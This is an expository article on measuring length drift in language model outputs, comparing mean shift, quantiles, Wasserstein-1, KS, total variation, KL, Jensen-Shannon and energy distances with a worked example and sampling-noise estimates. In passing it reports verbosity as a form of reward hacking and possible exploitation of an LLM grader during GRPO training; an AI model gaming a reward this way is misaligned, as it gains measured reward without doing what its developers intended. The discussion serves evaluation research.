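# Measuring length drift in language model outputs with distributional distances

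## What is length drift, and what is it measured against?

Length drift is a change in the length of a language model's outputs relative to a reference, such as the same model's outputs before a round of training. Developers who train a model to give better answers often find that they have also made the answers longer or shorter without intending to. A model can answer the same question in forty tokens (words or pieces of words) on one run and four hundred on the next, so drift is a shift between two distributions of lengths.

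### How a response gets its length

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them. One token in the vocabulary marks the end of the text, and the response is over when the software draws it. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) writes the output length as

$$L = \min\{t \ge 1 : x_t = \text{EOS}\},$$

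where $x_t$ is the token at step $t$ and EOS is the end-of-text (or end-of-sequence) token. The count includes that last token. It also includes any reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, which can be most of the total. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, measured a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on a set of everyday instructions and found that 74% of its 669 tokens per response were reasoning. Padding does not count. As *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, sets out, padding tokens only fill the places left over after the end-of-text token, so that every stored sequence has the same size.

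Operators also limit the number of tokens in a response. A response that reaches the limit stops there even if it is unfinished, so its recorded length is the limit rather than the length it would have had. Statisticians call this censoring.

The software draws a token at each step and ends the response when it draws the stop token, so a small change in the probability of that one token can change the average length substantially. For example, if the probability of stopping is $p$ at every step, the probability that a response runs past $n$ tokens is $(1-p)^n$. The average length is $1/p$, so lowering $p$ from 1% to 0.5% doubles it from 100 tokens to 200.

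Real stopping probabilities are not constant. A model that has opened a bracket in a piece of structured data will almost never stop before closing it. The scheduling paper builds this into a short argument. Suppose that each course a response can take has its own stopping rate $p$, and that rates near zero occur with density roughly $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, for some positive constants $c$ and $\alpha$. Averaging $(1-p)^n$ over those rates gives

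$$P(L > n) \sim \frac{c\,\Gamma(\alpha)}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, here just another constant. The tail falls as a power of $n$, much more slowly than in the constant case, so a few responses should be very long. The density is an assumption, but the paper's data at least look the way it predicts. For 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with 100 responses to each, the 99th percentile of length was on average almost eleven times the median.

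The model learns the stopping probability, and can learn one that is too high or too low. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites earlier findings that some translation models stop too early and that some vision-language models trained on long captions continue after describing everything relevant. The stopping probability also depends on the preceding text. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that networks trained to predict the end-of-text token track length in their internal states, but that this tracking generalises badly to sequences longer than those in training.

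The length distribution for a prompt is how often the model produces each output length when it answers that prompt repeatedly under fixed settings. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) generated 16 responses per prompt with two mid-sized open models. The length of a typical response differed from the median for its prompt by 11% to 18%, depending on the model and the kind of task. For six prompts they chose as examples, the longest response was two to four times the median.

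For a set of $m$ prompts, the length distribution is the mixture of the individual ones:

$$P(L = n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(L = n \mid \text{prompt } i).$$

Lengths in this mixture vary both between prompts and among responses to the same prompt. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) measured each kind of variation at the start of training as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the untuned model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it was 1.10 within prompts and 0.45 between them, so most of the spread came from differences among responses to the same prompt. For a model that had already learned to reason at length, the two were nearly equal, at 0.45 within prompts and 0.50 between them. A comparison therefore needs the same prompts on both sides, because harder prompts can lengthen the responses even if the model hasn't changed.

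### The procedures that change a model's outputs

Someone has usually trained the model further or filtered its outputs between measurements. A few procedures account for most of the length drift described in the literature.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model on example prompts and answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. Short examples do not always teach a model to give short answers, even though the end-of-text token is normally among the tokens it is trained on. Poddar and colleagues fine-tuned a wordy model, Phi-3-mini, on two sets of mostly brief reference answers, and the ratio of its response length to the reference length rose by about a quarter. They had not expected this, and suspect that the cause was too little fine-tuning or a stopping mechanism that the fine-tuning had disturbed.

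A reward model is a second model that predicts which responses people, or AI judges, will prefer. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The model gives each answer a score $R$, and in the usual setup the predicted probability that answer $y_1$ is preferred to answer $y_2$ is $e^{R(y_1)}/(e^{R(y_1)}+e^{R(y_2)})$. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

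Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts that score to work. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

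Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model as it was after fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the same response. A larger $\beta$ penalizes movement away from the reference model more heavily.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of the reference model.

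Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that developers often use for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or coding. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm computes $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$ within the group and makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, lists a default KL penalty of zero in version 0.22.1. With that default, no term in the objective keeps the model close to its reference.

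Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from a model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change the lengths of the responses a reader sees. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used length itself as the reward. Picking the longest of eight responses raised the average length from 100 tokens to 141 on questions from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human preference labels.

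### Drift needs a reference

More strictly, length drift is the shift between the model's length distribution and a reference distribution, which may come from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the training data, people or a different model. Verbosity drift is a shift towards longer outputs, and brevity drift is a shift towards shorter ones. Some drift is neither. For example, a model might answer every prompt in 200 tokens before training, then answer half of them in 100 and half in 300 afterwards. The average is still 200, so a study that reports only averages would miss the change.

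The choice of reference determines what the comparison can show. Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint shows how training changed the length of its outputs, provided that the prompts and sampling settings stay fixed. Comparing it with preference data shows whether it has merely come to match the lengths of the answers that people were judging. Human answers help show whether the model writes at the length a person would, and another model's outputs are the natural reference for someone deciding whether to switch. Research on the wording of outputs also requires a choice of reference. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines language drift as the expected KL divergence between a model and a distribution of human language, by analogy with a measure of forgetting that uses the divergence from the base model. Because the two measures use different references, a model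 could change a lot by one and very little by the other.

The WebGPT experiments of Singhal and colleagues show that the direction of length drift can depend on the reference. Their fine-tuned starting model averaged 100 tokens, and RLHF with a strong KL penalty raised the average to 120. The answers in the preference data used to train the reward model averaged 169 tokens, so the trained model's outputs were 20 tokens longer than the starting model's but 49 tokens shorter than the answers in the preference data. The comparison with the preference data is looser because that average covers preferred and rejected answers across the dataset, while the other two averages come from test questions. With the usual, weaker penalty, the model averaged 230 tokens, which is verbosity drift against either reference.

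The length of human answers isn't a neutral standard, because it varies with the task and the writer. Poddar and colleagues found that the human-written answers in the DOLLY dataset averaged 68 tokens, against 152 for Gemma-2-9B and 540 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each model splits text into tokens differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but that difference is too small to explain an eightfold gap. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) compared models with students and found that the models' written reflections were about 3.5 to 5 times as long, counted in characters. In *RECOM* (2026), which tested models on questions from Reddit with an instruction to stay under 50 words, some models wrote less than people did. The models' averages ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words, while the human replies averaged 19.

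None of these references determines the right length. A student who writes one line about a piece of code may have said all that was needed, or may have just wanted to finish the exercise.

### Why researchers watch length

Length is appealing partly because it is easy to measure. Counting tokens requires no human rater or judge model, and training software already does it. Hugging Face's trainer logs the mean, minimum and maximum response length, the same three figures for responses that ended on their own, and the share of responses that hit the length limit.

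Longer outputs also cost more money to produce. Poddar and colleagues report from their earlier work that the energy a model uses to answer correlates closely with output length, and depends more on output than on input. Hardware can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate the response one token at a time. Long responses also delay other users' requests, which is why the scheduling paper tries to predict them before generation starts.

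Training tends to change the length of a model's responses. RLHF often lengthens answers, as in the WebGPT case. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small Qwen3 models with GRPO and no effective KL penalty, using other language models to grade the responses against lists of criteria. On legal and financial tasks, the average response grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens, respectively, to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit. By the end, between 35% and 96% of responses hit that limit. In a run on medical questions with a weak grader, a smaller model's average response fell from 808 tokens to about one within forty steps, and its final score was below that of the untrained model.

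The collapse to one token is plainly a failure, whatever caused it, but the growth is harder to interpret. Plesner and colleagues say that their observations cannot distinguish useful elaboration from a reward that favours wordiness, or from exploitation of the grader. That caution seems right. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues lists verbosity among the forms of reward hacking, in which a model gains measured reward without doing what its developers wanted, but a longer answer may simply contain more of what the question called for. Token counts don't distinguish between useful and irrelevant text. When Poddar and colleagues marked up 500 responses by hand, about 42% of the text was the core answer and about 18% was irrelevant. Most of the rest was context and explanation, and whether that counts as waste depends on the reader.

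Some causes of length drift are unrelated to what the reward favours. Nohara and colleagues found that responses got shorter and test scores fell when they generated answers to 512 prompts at a time and updated the model on 32 at a time. When the two batch sizes were equal, responses got longer. Their measurements suggest that the cause was a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed by the generating software and by the training software. The wording of a prompt can also change response length without any training. In experiments by Poddar and colleagues, an instruction to give only the minimal answer shortened responses by up to 88%.

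The way output lengths are logged can create apparent drift. Nohara and colleagues tried a method that samples 16 responses and trains only on the 8 shortest. Early in training, their logs showed shorter outputs than the baseline because the logging code averaged only the 8 responses kept for training.

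## How is the gap between two length distributions turned into a number?

Studies of length drift usually report one number, the change in average length. There are several alternatives, and they can disagree about which of two models has drifted further. A small example, invented for illustration, shows how. Suppose that a model's responses before training are 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 tokens long, each with probability 1/5. These lengths form the reference distribution. Three differently trained versions of the model also have five equally likely lengths each:

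- model A: 150, 200, 250, 300, 350
- model B: 50, 100, 200, 300, 350
- model C: 100, 150, 200, 250, 1,300

Model A's responses are all 50 tokens longer than before. Model B's short responses are shorter and its long responses are longer. Model C differs from the reference only in its longest response.

### Mean shift and quantile differences

Write $X$ for an output length, $F(n)$ for the share of reference responses with at most $n$ tokens, and $G(n)$ for the same share in the model under study. $F$ and $G$ are cumulative distribution functions, and both climb from 0 to 1 as $n$ grows. The mean shift is

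$$\Delta\mu = \mathbb{E}_G[X] - \mathbb{E}_F[X].$$

It is measured in tokens, and its sign gives the direction of the drift. It is +50 for model A and +200 for model C. For model B it is zero, although four of the five lengths changed, because the increases and decreases cancel.

A quantile difference compares the two distributions at a single rank. Let $F^{-1}(q)$ be the smallest length that at least a share $q$ of the reference responses do not exceed, so that $F^{-1}(0.5)$ is the median. The difference at rank $q$ is

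$$\Delta(q) = G^{-1}(q) - F^{-1}(q),$$

again in tokens. The median rises by 50 in model A and stays at 200 in models B and C. The longest fifth of responses gains 50 tokens in A, 50 in B and 1,000 in C. An analyst who checked only the median would miss the drift in B and C, and one who checked only the longest responses would miss that B's short answers had become shorter.

In real data, lengths can also shift in opposite directions at different ranks. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, compared real conversations with ones in which a language model played the customer. The simulated conversations were longer at the median, with six customer messages compared with three in the real ones, but shorter near the top. The 95th percentile of the real conversations was ten customer messages, while no simulated conversation went past eight and a quarter of them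 stopped at exactly eight.

### The area between two cumulative curves

The Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) takes every rank into account. If each distribution is pictured as piles of probability along the length axis, and moving a probability $w$ by $d$ tokens is counted as $w \times d$ units of work, then W1 is the least total work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance.

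For lengths, the plan that moves probability the least total distance can be found without a search. Consider the boundary between $n$ and $n+1$ tokens. The reference has a share $F(n)$ of its probability at or below $n$, and the model has $G(n)$. Any plan must move at least $|F(n)-G(n)|$ of the probability across that boundary, and each crossing adds one token to the distance moved. The total distance, weighted by the probability moved, is therefore at least the sum of these gaps over all boundaries.

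One plan reaches that minimum. It matches the shortest responses with the shortest, the next shortest with the next shortest, and so on. Under this plan probability never crosses the same boundary in both directions, so exactly $|F(n)-G(n)|$ crosses at each one. Therefore

$$W_1(F,G) = \sum_{n \ge 0} |F(n)-G(n)| = \int_0^1 |F^{-1}(q)-G^{-1}(q)|\,dq.$$

On a chart of the two cumulative curves, the sum is the area between them. The integral is the same area, cut into horizontal strips instead of vertical ones, and it shows that W1 is the average absolute quantile difference. With $N$ responses on each side, the formula reduces to sorting both lists and averaging the gaps:

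$$W_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_{(i)} - b_{(i)}|,$$

where $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th shortest lengths. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models produce random samples, uses this form.

In the example, both methods give model A a W1 of 50 tokens. Its curve lies 0.2 below the reference curve from 100 to 350 tokens, an area of $0.2 \times 250 = 50$ tokens, and sorting gives five gaps of 50 tokens each. Model B's curve is 0.2 away from the reference between 50 and 150 tokens and again between 250 and 350, so its W1 is 40. Model C's curve is 0.2 away from 300 to 1,300 tokens, so its W1 is 200.

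One long response in every five accounts for all of C's distance, and W1 alone does not distinguish this from every response gaining 200 tokens.

### Lengthening and shortening

W1 also has no sign. To recover the direction, split the area according to which curve is on top:

$$L = \sum_{n \ge 0} \max\{F(n)-G(n),\,0\}, \qquad S = \sum_{n \ge 0} \max\{G(n)-F(n),\,0\}.$$

Here $L$ is the lengthening part of the area, not an output length. Where $F(n)$ is larger than $G(n)$, fewer of the model's responses have ended by $n$ tokens, so this part of the area comes from longer responses. $S$ is the shortening part, and the whole area is $W_1 = L + S$.

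The mean shift is their difference. The average of any length distribution equals the sum of the probabilities of running past each $n$, that is, $\mathbb{E}_F[X] = \sum_{n\ge0}(1-F(n))$. Subtracting the reference average from the model's gives

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_{n \ge 0}\left(F(n)-G(n)\right) = L - S.$$

W1 is therefore never smaller than the absolute mean shift, and the two are equal only when $L$ or $S$ is zero. For model A, $L = 50$ and $S = 0$. For model B, $L$ and $S$ are both 20, so its mean did not move. For model C, $L = 200$ and $S = 0$.

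W1 is always at least the difference between the two means, so older studies that report only average lengths still provide a lower bound on it. Singhal and colleagues gave no distance between length distributions for their WebGPT experiment, but the average rose from 100 tokens to 230, so W1 for the pooled answers must be at least 130 tokens.

When a study reports both W1 and the averages, a reader can calculate the two parts as $L = (W_1+\Delta\mu)/2$ and $S = (W_1-\Delta\mu)/2$. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports both for language models that imitate chatbot users. Seven simulated users attempted the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations, and the study compared how many words users wrote per conversation. For five of the seven, W1 matched the absolute mean shift to within a word, so almost all of their drift went in one direction. For example,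 real users averaged 150 words, while GPT-4o-mini with a generic persona averaged 418, a shift of 268, and its W1 was 267.8.

Gemma 3 with the same generic persona, by contrast, averaged 159 words more than real users but had a W1 of 208.8, which works out to about 184 words of lengthening and 25 of shortening. The number of turns is a clearer example of a difference that averages hide. Two simulators matched the real average of 7.01 turns exactly, yet their W1 distances were 0.91 and 1.23 turns. The rules of the simulation may explain part of this, since it could not end before the fourth turn or continue after the tenth.

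These figures suggest that W1 is most useful when the mean shift is small. When a whole distribution moves far in one direction, W1 adds almost no information beyond the averages.

### Measures that leave out how far lengths moved

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves:

$$D_{\mathrm{KS}} = \max_n |F(n)-G(n)|.$$

The KS distance is a share of responses, between 0 and 1. A value of 0.2 means that at the length where the two distributions differ most, the percentage of responses that have already ended differs by 20 points. All three models in the example score 0.2 because KS depends only on the size of this largest gap, not on the range of lengths the gap covers. KS also doesn't show whether responses got longer or shorter, and a change confined to the longest 1% of responses cannot raise it above 0.01, however long those responses become.

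Researchers like KS because it comes with a standard significance test. *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts* (2024) uses KS to test whether two distributions differ and W1 to compare the size of the difference across models. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated Reddit discussions, also uses both measures. It decides pass or fail with a KS test and a rank test, and reports W1 for the size of the gap. One of its twelve metrics is the variation in comment length within a thread, relative to the average length. In the paper's example pair of threads, this is 0.79 for the real discussion and 0.18 for the simulated one, whose comments are all about equally long.

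Total variation distance works on the probabilities of individual lengths. If $f(n)$ and $g(n)$ are the probabilities of exactly $n$ tokens, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \max_{A}\left|\sum_{n \in A} \left(f(n)-g(n)\right)\right| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_n |f(n)-g(n)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of lengths. It too lies between 0 and 1. Models A and C each score 0.2, since each has swapped one of the five reference lengths for a new one, and model B scores 0.4. Total variation therefore ranks B as the furthest from the reference, while W1 ranks it as the closest. It can also exaggerate tiny changes. Adding a single token to each of the five reference responses leaves no length in common, so total variation jumps to its maximum of 1, while W1 is just one token.

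The KL divergence from the reference is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F\,\|\,G) = \sum_n f(n)\log\frac{f(n)}{g(n)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to a length that occurs in the reference, as happens with all three models. Reversing the order of the distributions also gives an infinite value for all three, because each model produces a length that the reference lacks.

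Analysts avoid this by smoothing the probabilities or grouping lengths into bins. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), which tests whether models can sample from named distributions, computes KL from histograms. The result then depends on the choice of bins. With one bin for lengths up to 200 tokens and another for everything longer, the divergence is 0.08 nats for model A and exactly zero for B and C. Smoothing is equally arbitrary, since the divergence is about 1.1 nats if model A is given a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the missing 100-token answer, and about 2.4 nats if the chance is one in a million.

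The KL penalty used in training compares whole responses, so it is different from KL over lengths. KL over lengths can never exceed KL over whole responses when both are computed in the same direction.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (F+G)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,M).$$

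The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, never exceeds $\log 2$, and is defined even for distributions that do not overlap (*UnpredictaBench*). However, any two distributions with no lengths in common score this maximum, about 0.69 nats, whether they are one token apart or a thousand.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of survey answers, gives the general objection to KL and Jensen-Shannon. Both count a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" as heavily as a move to "strongly disagree", while W1 counts the first as smaller. The argument is stronger for lengths than for opinions, because tokens are equal units of length, while treating the steps of an opinion scale as equal is an assumption.

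Scores between 0 and 1 are nevertheless convenient for monitoring software, and at least one commercial product applies them to length. IBM's *Output metadata drift evaluation metric*, a documentation page for its watsonx.governance service, covers the character, word and token counts of a model's outputs. If a count has fewer distinct values than the binary logarithm of the number of records, the software treats it as discrete and uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. For 10,000 responses the threshold is about 13 distinct values, so token counts will usually be treated as continuous. For continuous counts, IBM uses total variation and one minus the overlap of the two density curves, which are equal when both curves have an area of 1. An operator who sees a score of 0.4 can tell that much of the distribution has moved, but not whether it has moved by five tokens or five hundred.

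Energy distance lies between W1 and the measures that leave out distance. For independent draws $X, X'$ from the reference and $Y, Y'$ from the model, its squared form is

$$D_{\mathrm{E}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'| = 2\sum_{n\ge0}\left(F(n)-G(n)\right)^2.$$

This form of the energy distance is in tokens, though some software reports its square root. Squaring gives tall gaps between the curves more weight than low, wide ones, so a change in many responses counts for more than a large change in a few. Model C has an energy distance of 80. If every reference response instead became 200 tokens longer, W1 would again be 200, but the energy distance would be 240. The disadvantage of the energy distance is that it has no everyday meaning, whereas W1 is an average number of tokens.

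| Measure | Unit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | tokens | +50 | 0 | +200 |
| Median difference | tokens | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| W1 | tokens | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Lengthening / shortening | tokens | 50 / 0 | 20 / 20 | 200 / 0 |
| KS distance | share | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total variation | share | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| KL from the reference, no bins | nats | infinite | infinite | infinite |
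| KL from the reference, two bins | nats | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | nats | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Energy distance (squared form) | tokens | 20 | 16 | 80 |

### Tokens, proportions and logarithms

An extra 50 tokens doubles the length of a 50-token answer but adds only 1% to a 5,000-token one. Dividing W1 by the reference mean accounts for this difference. In the example the mean is 200 tokens, so the three models score 0.25, 0.20 and 1.00. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of models that share a reference, but it makes drift in short answers comparable with drift in long reasoning.

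Other divisors are less suitable. *ChronoCulture* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, divides W1 by the range of the answer scale. That works for survey questions because their scales have fixed ends. Lengths have no natural upper limit, and if W1 is divided by the range of observed lengths, an extreme response can widen the range and lower the score. Model A would score 50/250, or 0.20, and model C 200/1,200, or 0.17, even though C's W1 is four times as large.

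Another option is to compute W1 on the logarithms of the lengths. Logarithms preserve the order of the responses, so the sorted pairs stay the same, and a pair with lengths $a$ and $b$ contributes $|\ln(b/a)|$. Halving a length then counts as much as doubling it. Models A, B and C score 0.25, 0.29 and 0.29. B now scores higher than A because B's shortest answer fell by half, and C no longer scores far above the others. The signed average for B is −0.15, a 14% fall in the geometric mean. Model B therefore shows brevity drift on a logarithmic scale, even though its mean length in tokens did not change.

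Both results are correct. An operator who pays by the token needs the first, and someone who thinks a doubling matters equally at any length will prefer the second. KS, total variation and the two divergences give the same value either way when they are computed without bins, because relabelling the lengths doesn't change any probability.

### One distribution or one for each prompt

All of these measures can miss drift entirely if the analyst pools the lengths across prompts first. Suppose a model always answers one prompt in 50 tokens and another in 500, and after training the two lengths are swapped. The pooled distribution is still half at 50 and half at 500, so W1, the mean shift, KS and every other measure in the table are zero. When W1 is computed separately for each prompt, it is 450 tokens for both.

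Pooling can only reduce W1 or leave it unchanged. For $m$ prompts with equal weight, each pooled curve is the average of the curves for the individual prompts, so gaps with opposite signs at the same length cancel:

$$W_1(\bar F, \bar G) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} W_1(F_i, G_i).$$

The left side is pooled drift and the right side is per-prompt drift. The mean shift is the same for both, so a published change in average length is a lower bound on each.

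A complete swap is unlikely in practice, but Liu and colleagues found something that resembles a mild one. Their conversations came from 16 subject areas, and they checked whether simulated users took more turns in the areas where real users did. GPT-5.2 with a persona written for each task was one of two simulators with exactly the right average number of turns, but its correlation with real users across the subject areas was −0.28. With only 16 areas, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship, but the simulator clearly didn't match how real users' turn counts varied by subject.

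Measuring drift per prompt requires several responses to each prompt, because random differences between small samples inflate the distance. Prompts with long answers can also dominate the average unless the analyst divides each distance by that prompt's mean reference length.

### Distances in earlier research on text

Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, trained several kinds of language model on English Wikipedia and generated a million texts for each setting. They then computed the KS distance between the lengths of those texts and the lengths of held-out Wikipedia texts. For the four neural models, the distance was between 0.014 and 0.037 with plain random sampling, and between 0.477 and 0.516 with beam sampling, which carries several partial texts forward and keeps the most probable ones.

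Meister and Cotterell concluded that the method of generation, not the model, may be responsible for the bias towards short texts that earlier papers had attributed to models of this type. For the study of drift, the result means that a change in sampling settings can move the length distribution a long way while the weights stay the same. Neither the KS values nor their statistical significance shows how many tokens the change amounted to. With a million texts on each side, even the gap of 0.014 was highly significant, and Meister and Cotterell warn that trivial differences will be significant in samples this large.

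The paper's formula for total variation, which it applies to word frequencies rather than lengths, also differs from the usual one. The paper's formula takes the largest gap at any single value, while the usual one takes the largest gap over any set of values. For model B, the paper's formula would give 0.2 instead of 0.4, so a total variation figure should be reported with its formula.

Meister and Cotterell pooled all their texts. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) argued for comparing distributions separately for each input, and for using W1 as well as the difference in means. They collected several human texts and several generated texts for each input in translation, simplification, storytelling and dialogue, and measured how much the texts for one input differed from each other in wording, grammar and meaning. Some of the resulting distributions had more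 than one peak, and in those cases the difference in means did not fully describe how they differed.

In their figures for stories by GPT-2, the mean difference from human variability was −0.001 and the average W1 was 0.075, on a scale from 0 to 1 for differences in wording. This contrast overstates the case because positive and negative differences across prompts offset each other in the mean, while W1 can never be negative. A fairer comparison is with the average W1 between two groups of human writers, which was 0.026. GPT-2's average was still almost three times that.

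Giulianelli and colleagues also prefer W1 because, they argue, KS and total variation require binning. That objection is fair for total variation on continuous scores but not for KS, which compares cumulative curves and needs no bins. Their generated texts would not have suited a study of length, because they stopped generation at 100 tokens, while the human stories averaged about 700.

The same problem with averages appears outside text. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used language models in place of people in nine experiments on business decisions. The models often reproduced the direction of the original effects, but W1 showed that they often failed to reproduce the full range of human decisions, and a mismatch in spread was an important part of the gap.

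Some well-known distances between sets of texts do not measure length. *MAUVE* (2021) scores the gap between human and machine writing. It treats text length as an experimental condition and plots how the score changes as texts grow longer. *SOL* (2026) computes a Wasserstein distance between the internal states a language model produces as it reads the texts. It gives each text a total weight of one, spread evenly over its tokens, so the comparison does not directly use the number of tokens.

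Work on simulated users comes closest to measuring length drift with W1. Before Liu and colleagues, *Multi-trait User Simulation with Adaptive Decoding for Conversational Task Assistants* (Ferreira, Semedo and Magalhães, 2024) used W1 for the number of turns and the number of words per message in conversations with a cooking assistant. For a talkative user, the W1 distance from the reference distribution was 2.10 words per message for a single model trained on every type of user and 0.12 for a model trained only on talkative users. For an ordinary user, the single model did better, at 0.12 against 0.26. The same table reports KS distances for traits such as fluency, so its numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows that use different measures.

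No published study appears to report W1 between an assistant's response lengths before and after training. Studies that compare the two mostly report average lengths, and the difference between those averages is a lower bound on W1.

### Which measure suits which purpose

The mean shift is the right number for budgeting, because the total bill depends on the average length and the number of responses. Someone setting a token limit or predicting the slowest replies needs upper quantiles, such as the 95th and 99th percentiles.

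W1 in tokens is the best single measure of how far lengths have moved, provided the mean shift appears next to it to show whether responses got longer or shorter. If both models answered the same prompts several times, the per-prompt version is better because it also detects changes that cancel out across prompts. Dividing by the reference mean helps when the comparison covers tasks with very different answer lengths. Taking logarithms of the lengths is better when a few very long responses would otherwise dominate the result.

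KS suits a test of whether two samples differ. Total variation is useful when exact lengths matter, such as when a new template may have added a fixed line to every answer. Jensen-Shannon works for a dashboard that needs a score with a fixed maximum, as long as the operator can also see the change in tokens. Energy distance makes sense if a moderate change in most responses should count for more than an extreme change in a few. KL over lengths is hard to recommend as a general measure because its value on real samples depends heavily on the choice of bins or smoothing.

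## How is length drift estimated from a limited sample?

W1 and the other measures compare two complete length distributions, but an analyst has only a sample of responses from each model. Two samples from an unchanged model differ by chance, and a token limit cuts off the longest responses, so their full lengths are unknown. An estimate of length drift has to allow for both effects.

### The procedure

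To compare a trained model with its reference model, an analyst can proceed as follows.

1. Fix the conditions. Both models get the same prompts, the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is) and the same token limit.
2. Draw several responses to each prompt from each model, in equal numbers, and record whether each one ended on its own or hit the limit.
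3. Count all the lengths with one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because models may split the same text differently.
4. Compute W1 and the mean shift, both pooled and per prompt.
5. Draw a second set of responses from the reference model and compute the distance between its two sets. This distance is the noise floor.
6. Run a permutation test to see whether chance alone could explain the distance between the models.
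7. Resample whole prompts to get an interval for the size of the drift.

Kaplan (2026) followed a similar plan in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to measure disposition drift, a change in a model's tendencies, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests. Kaplan criticizes most earlier studies of such drift for reporting a before-and-after difference without showing how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ, and this criticism applies equally to length.

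### Why an unchanged model has a distance above zero

Chance differences between two samples can cancel out in a mean shift, but not in W1. In *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*, Jang, Won and colleagues (2025) write the expected distance between two samples as the average expected gap between their sorted values. The tenth-shortest response in one sample almost never has exactly the same length as the tenth-shortest in the other, and every such gap adds to the distance.

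The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that both samples contain $n$ independent responses from a distribution with cumulative function $F$. At any length $x$, the share of a sample with at most $x$ tokens is an average of $n$ yes-or-no outcomes, so its variance is $F(x)(1-F(x))/n$. The difference between the two shares has a mean of zero and twice that variance. For large $n$ the difference is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Adding up these average gaps over all lengths gives

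$$\mathbb{E}[W_1] \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi n}} \int \sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(x))}\;dx.$$

As an illustration, let lengths be uniform between 0 and 400 tokens, so that $F(x) = x/400$. Substituting $u = x/400$ turns the integral into $400\int_0^1\sqrt{u(1-u)}\,du$. The curve $\sqrt{u(1-u)}$ is a semicircle of radius 1/2, with an area of $\pi/8$, so the integral is $400 \times \pi/8 \approx 157.1$. Therefore

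$$\mathbb{E}[W_1] \approx \frac{177.2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 responses on each side, an unchanged model has an expected W1 of about 17.7 tokens. With 1,000 it is 5.6, and with 10,000 it is 1.8. Halving this sampling noise takes four times as many responses.

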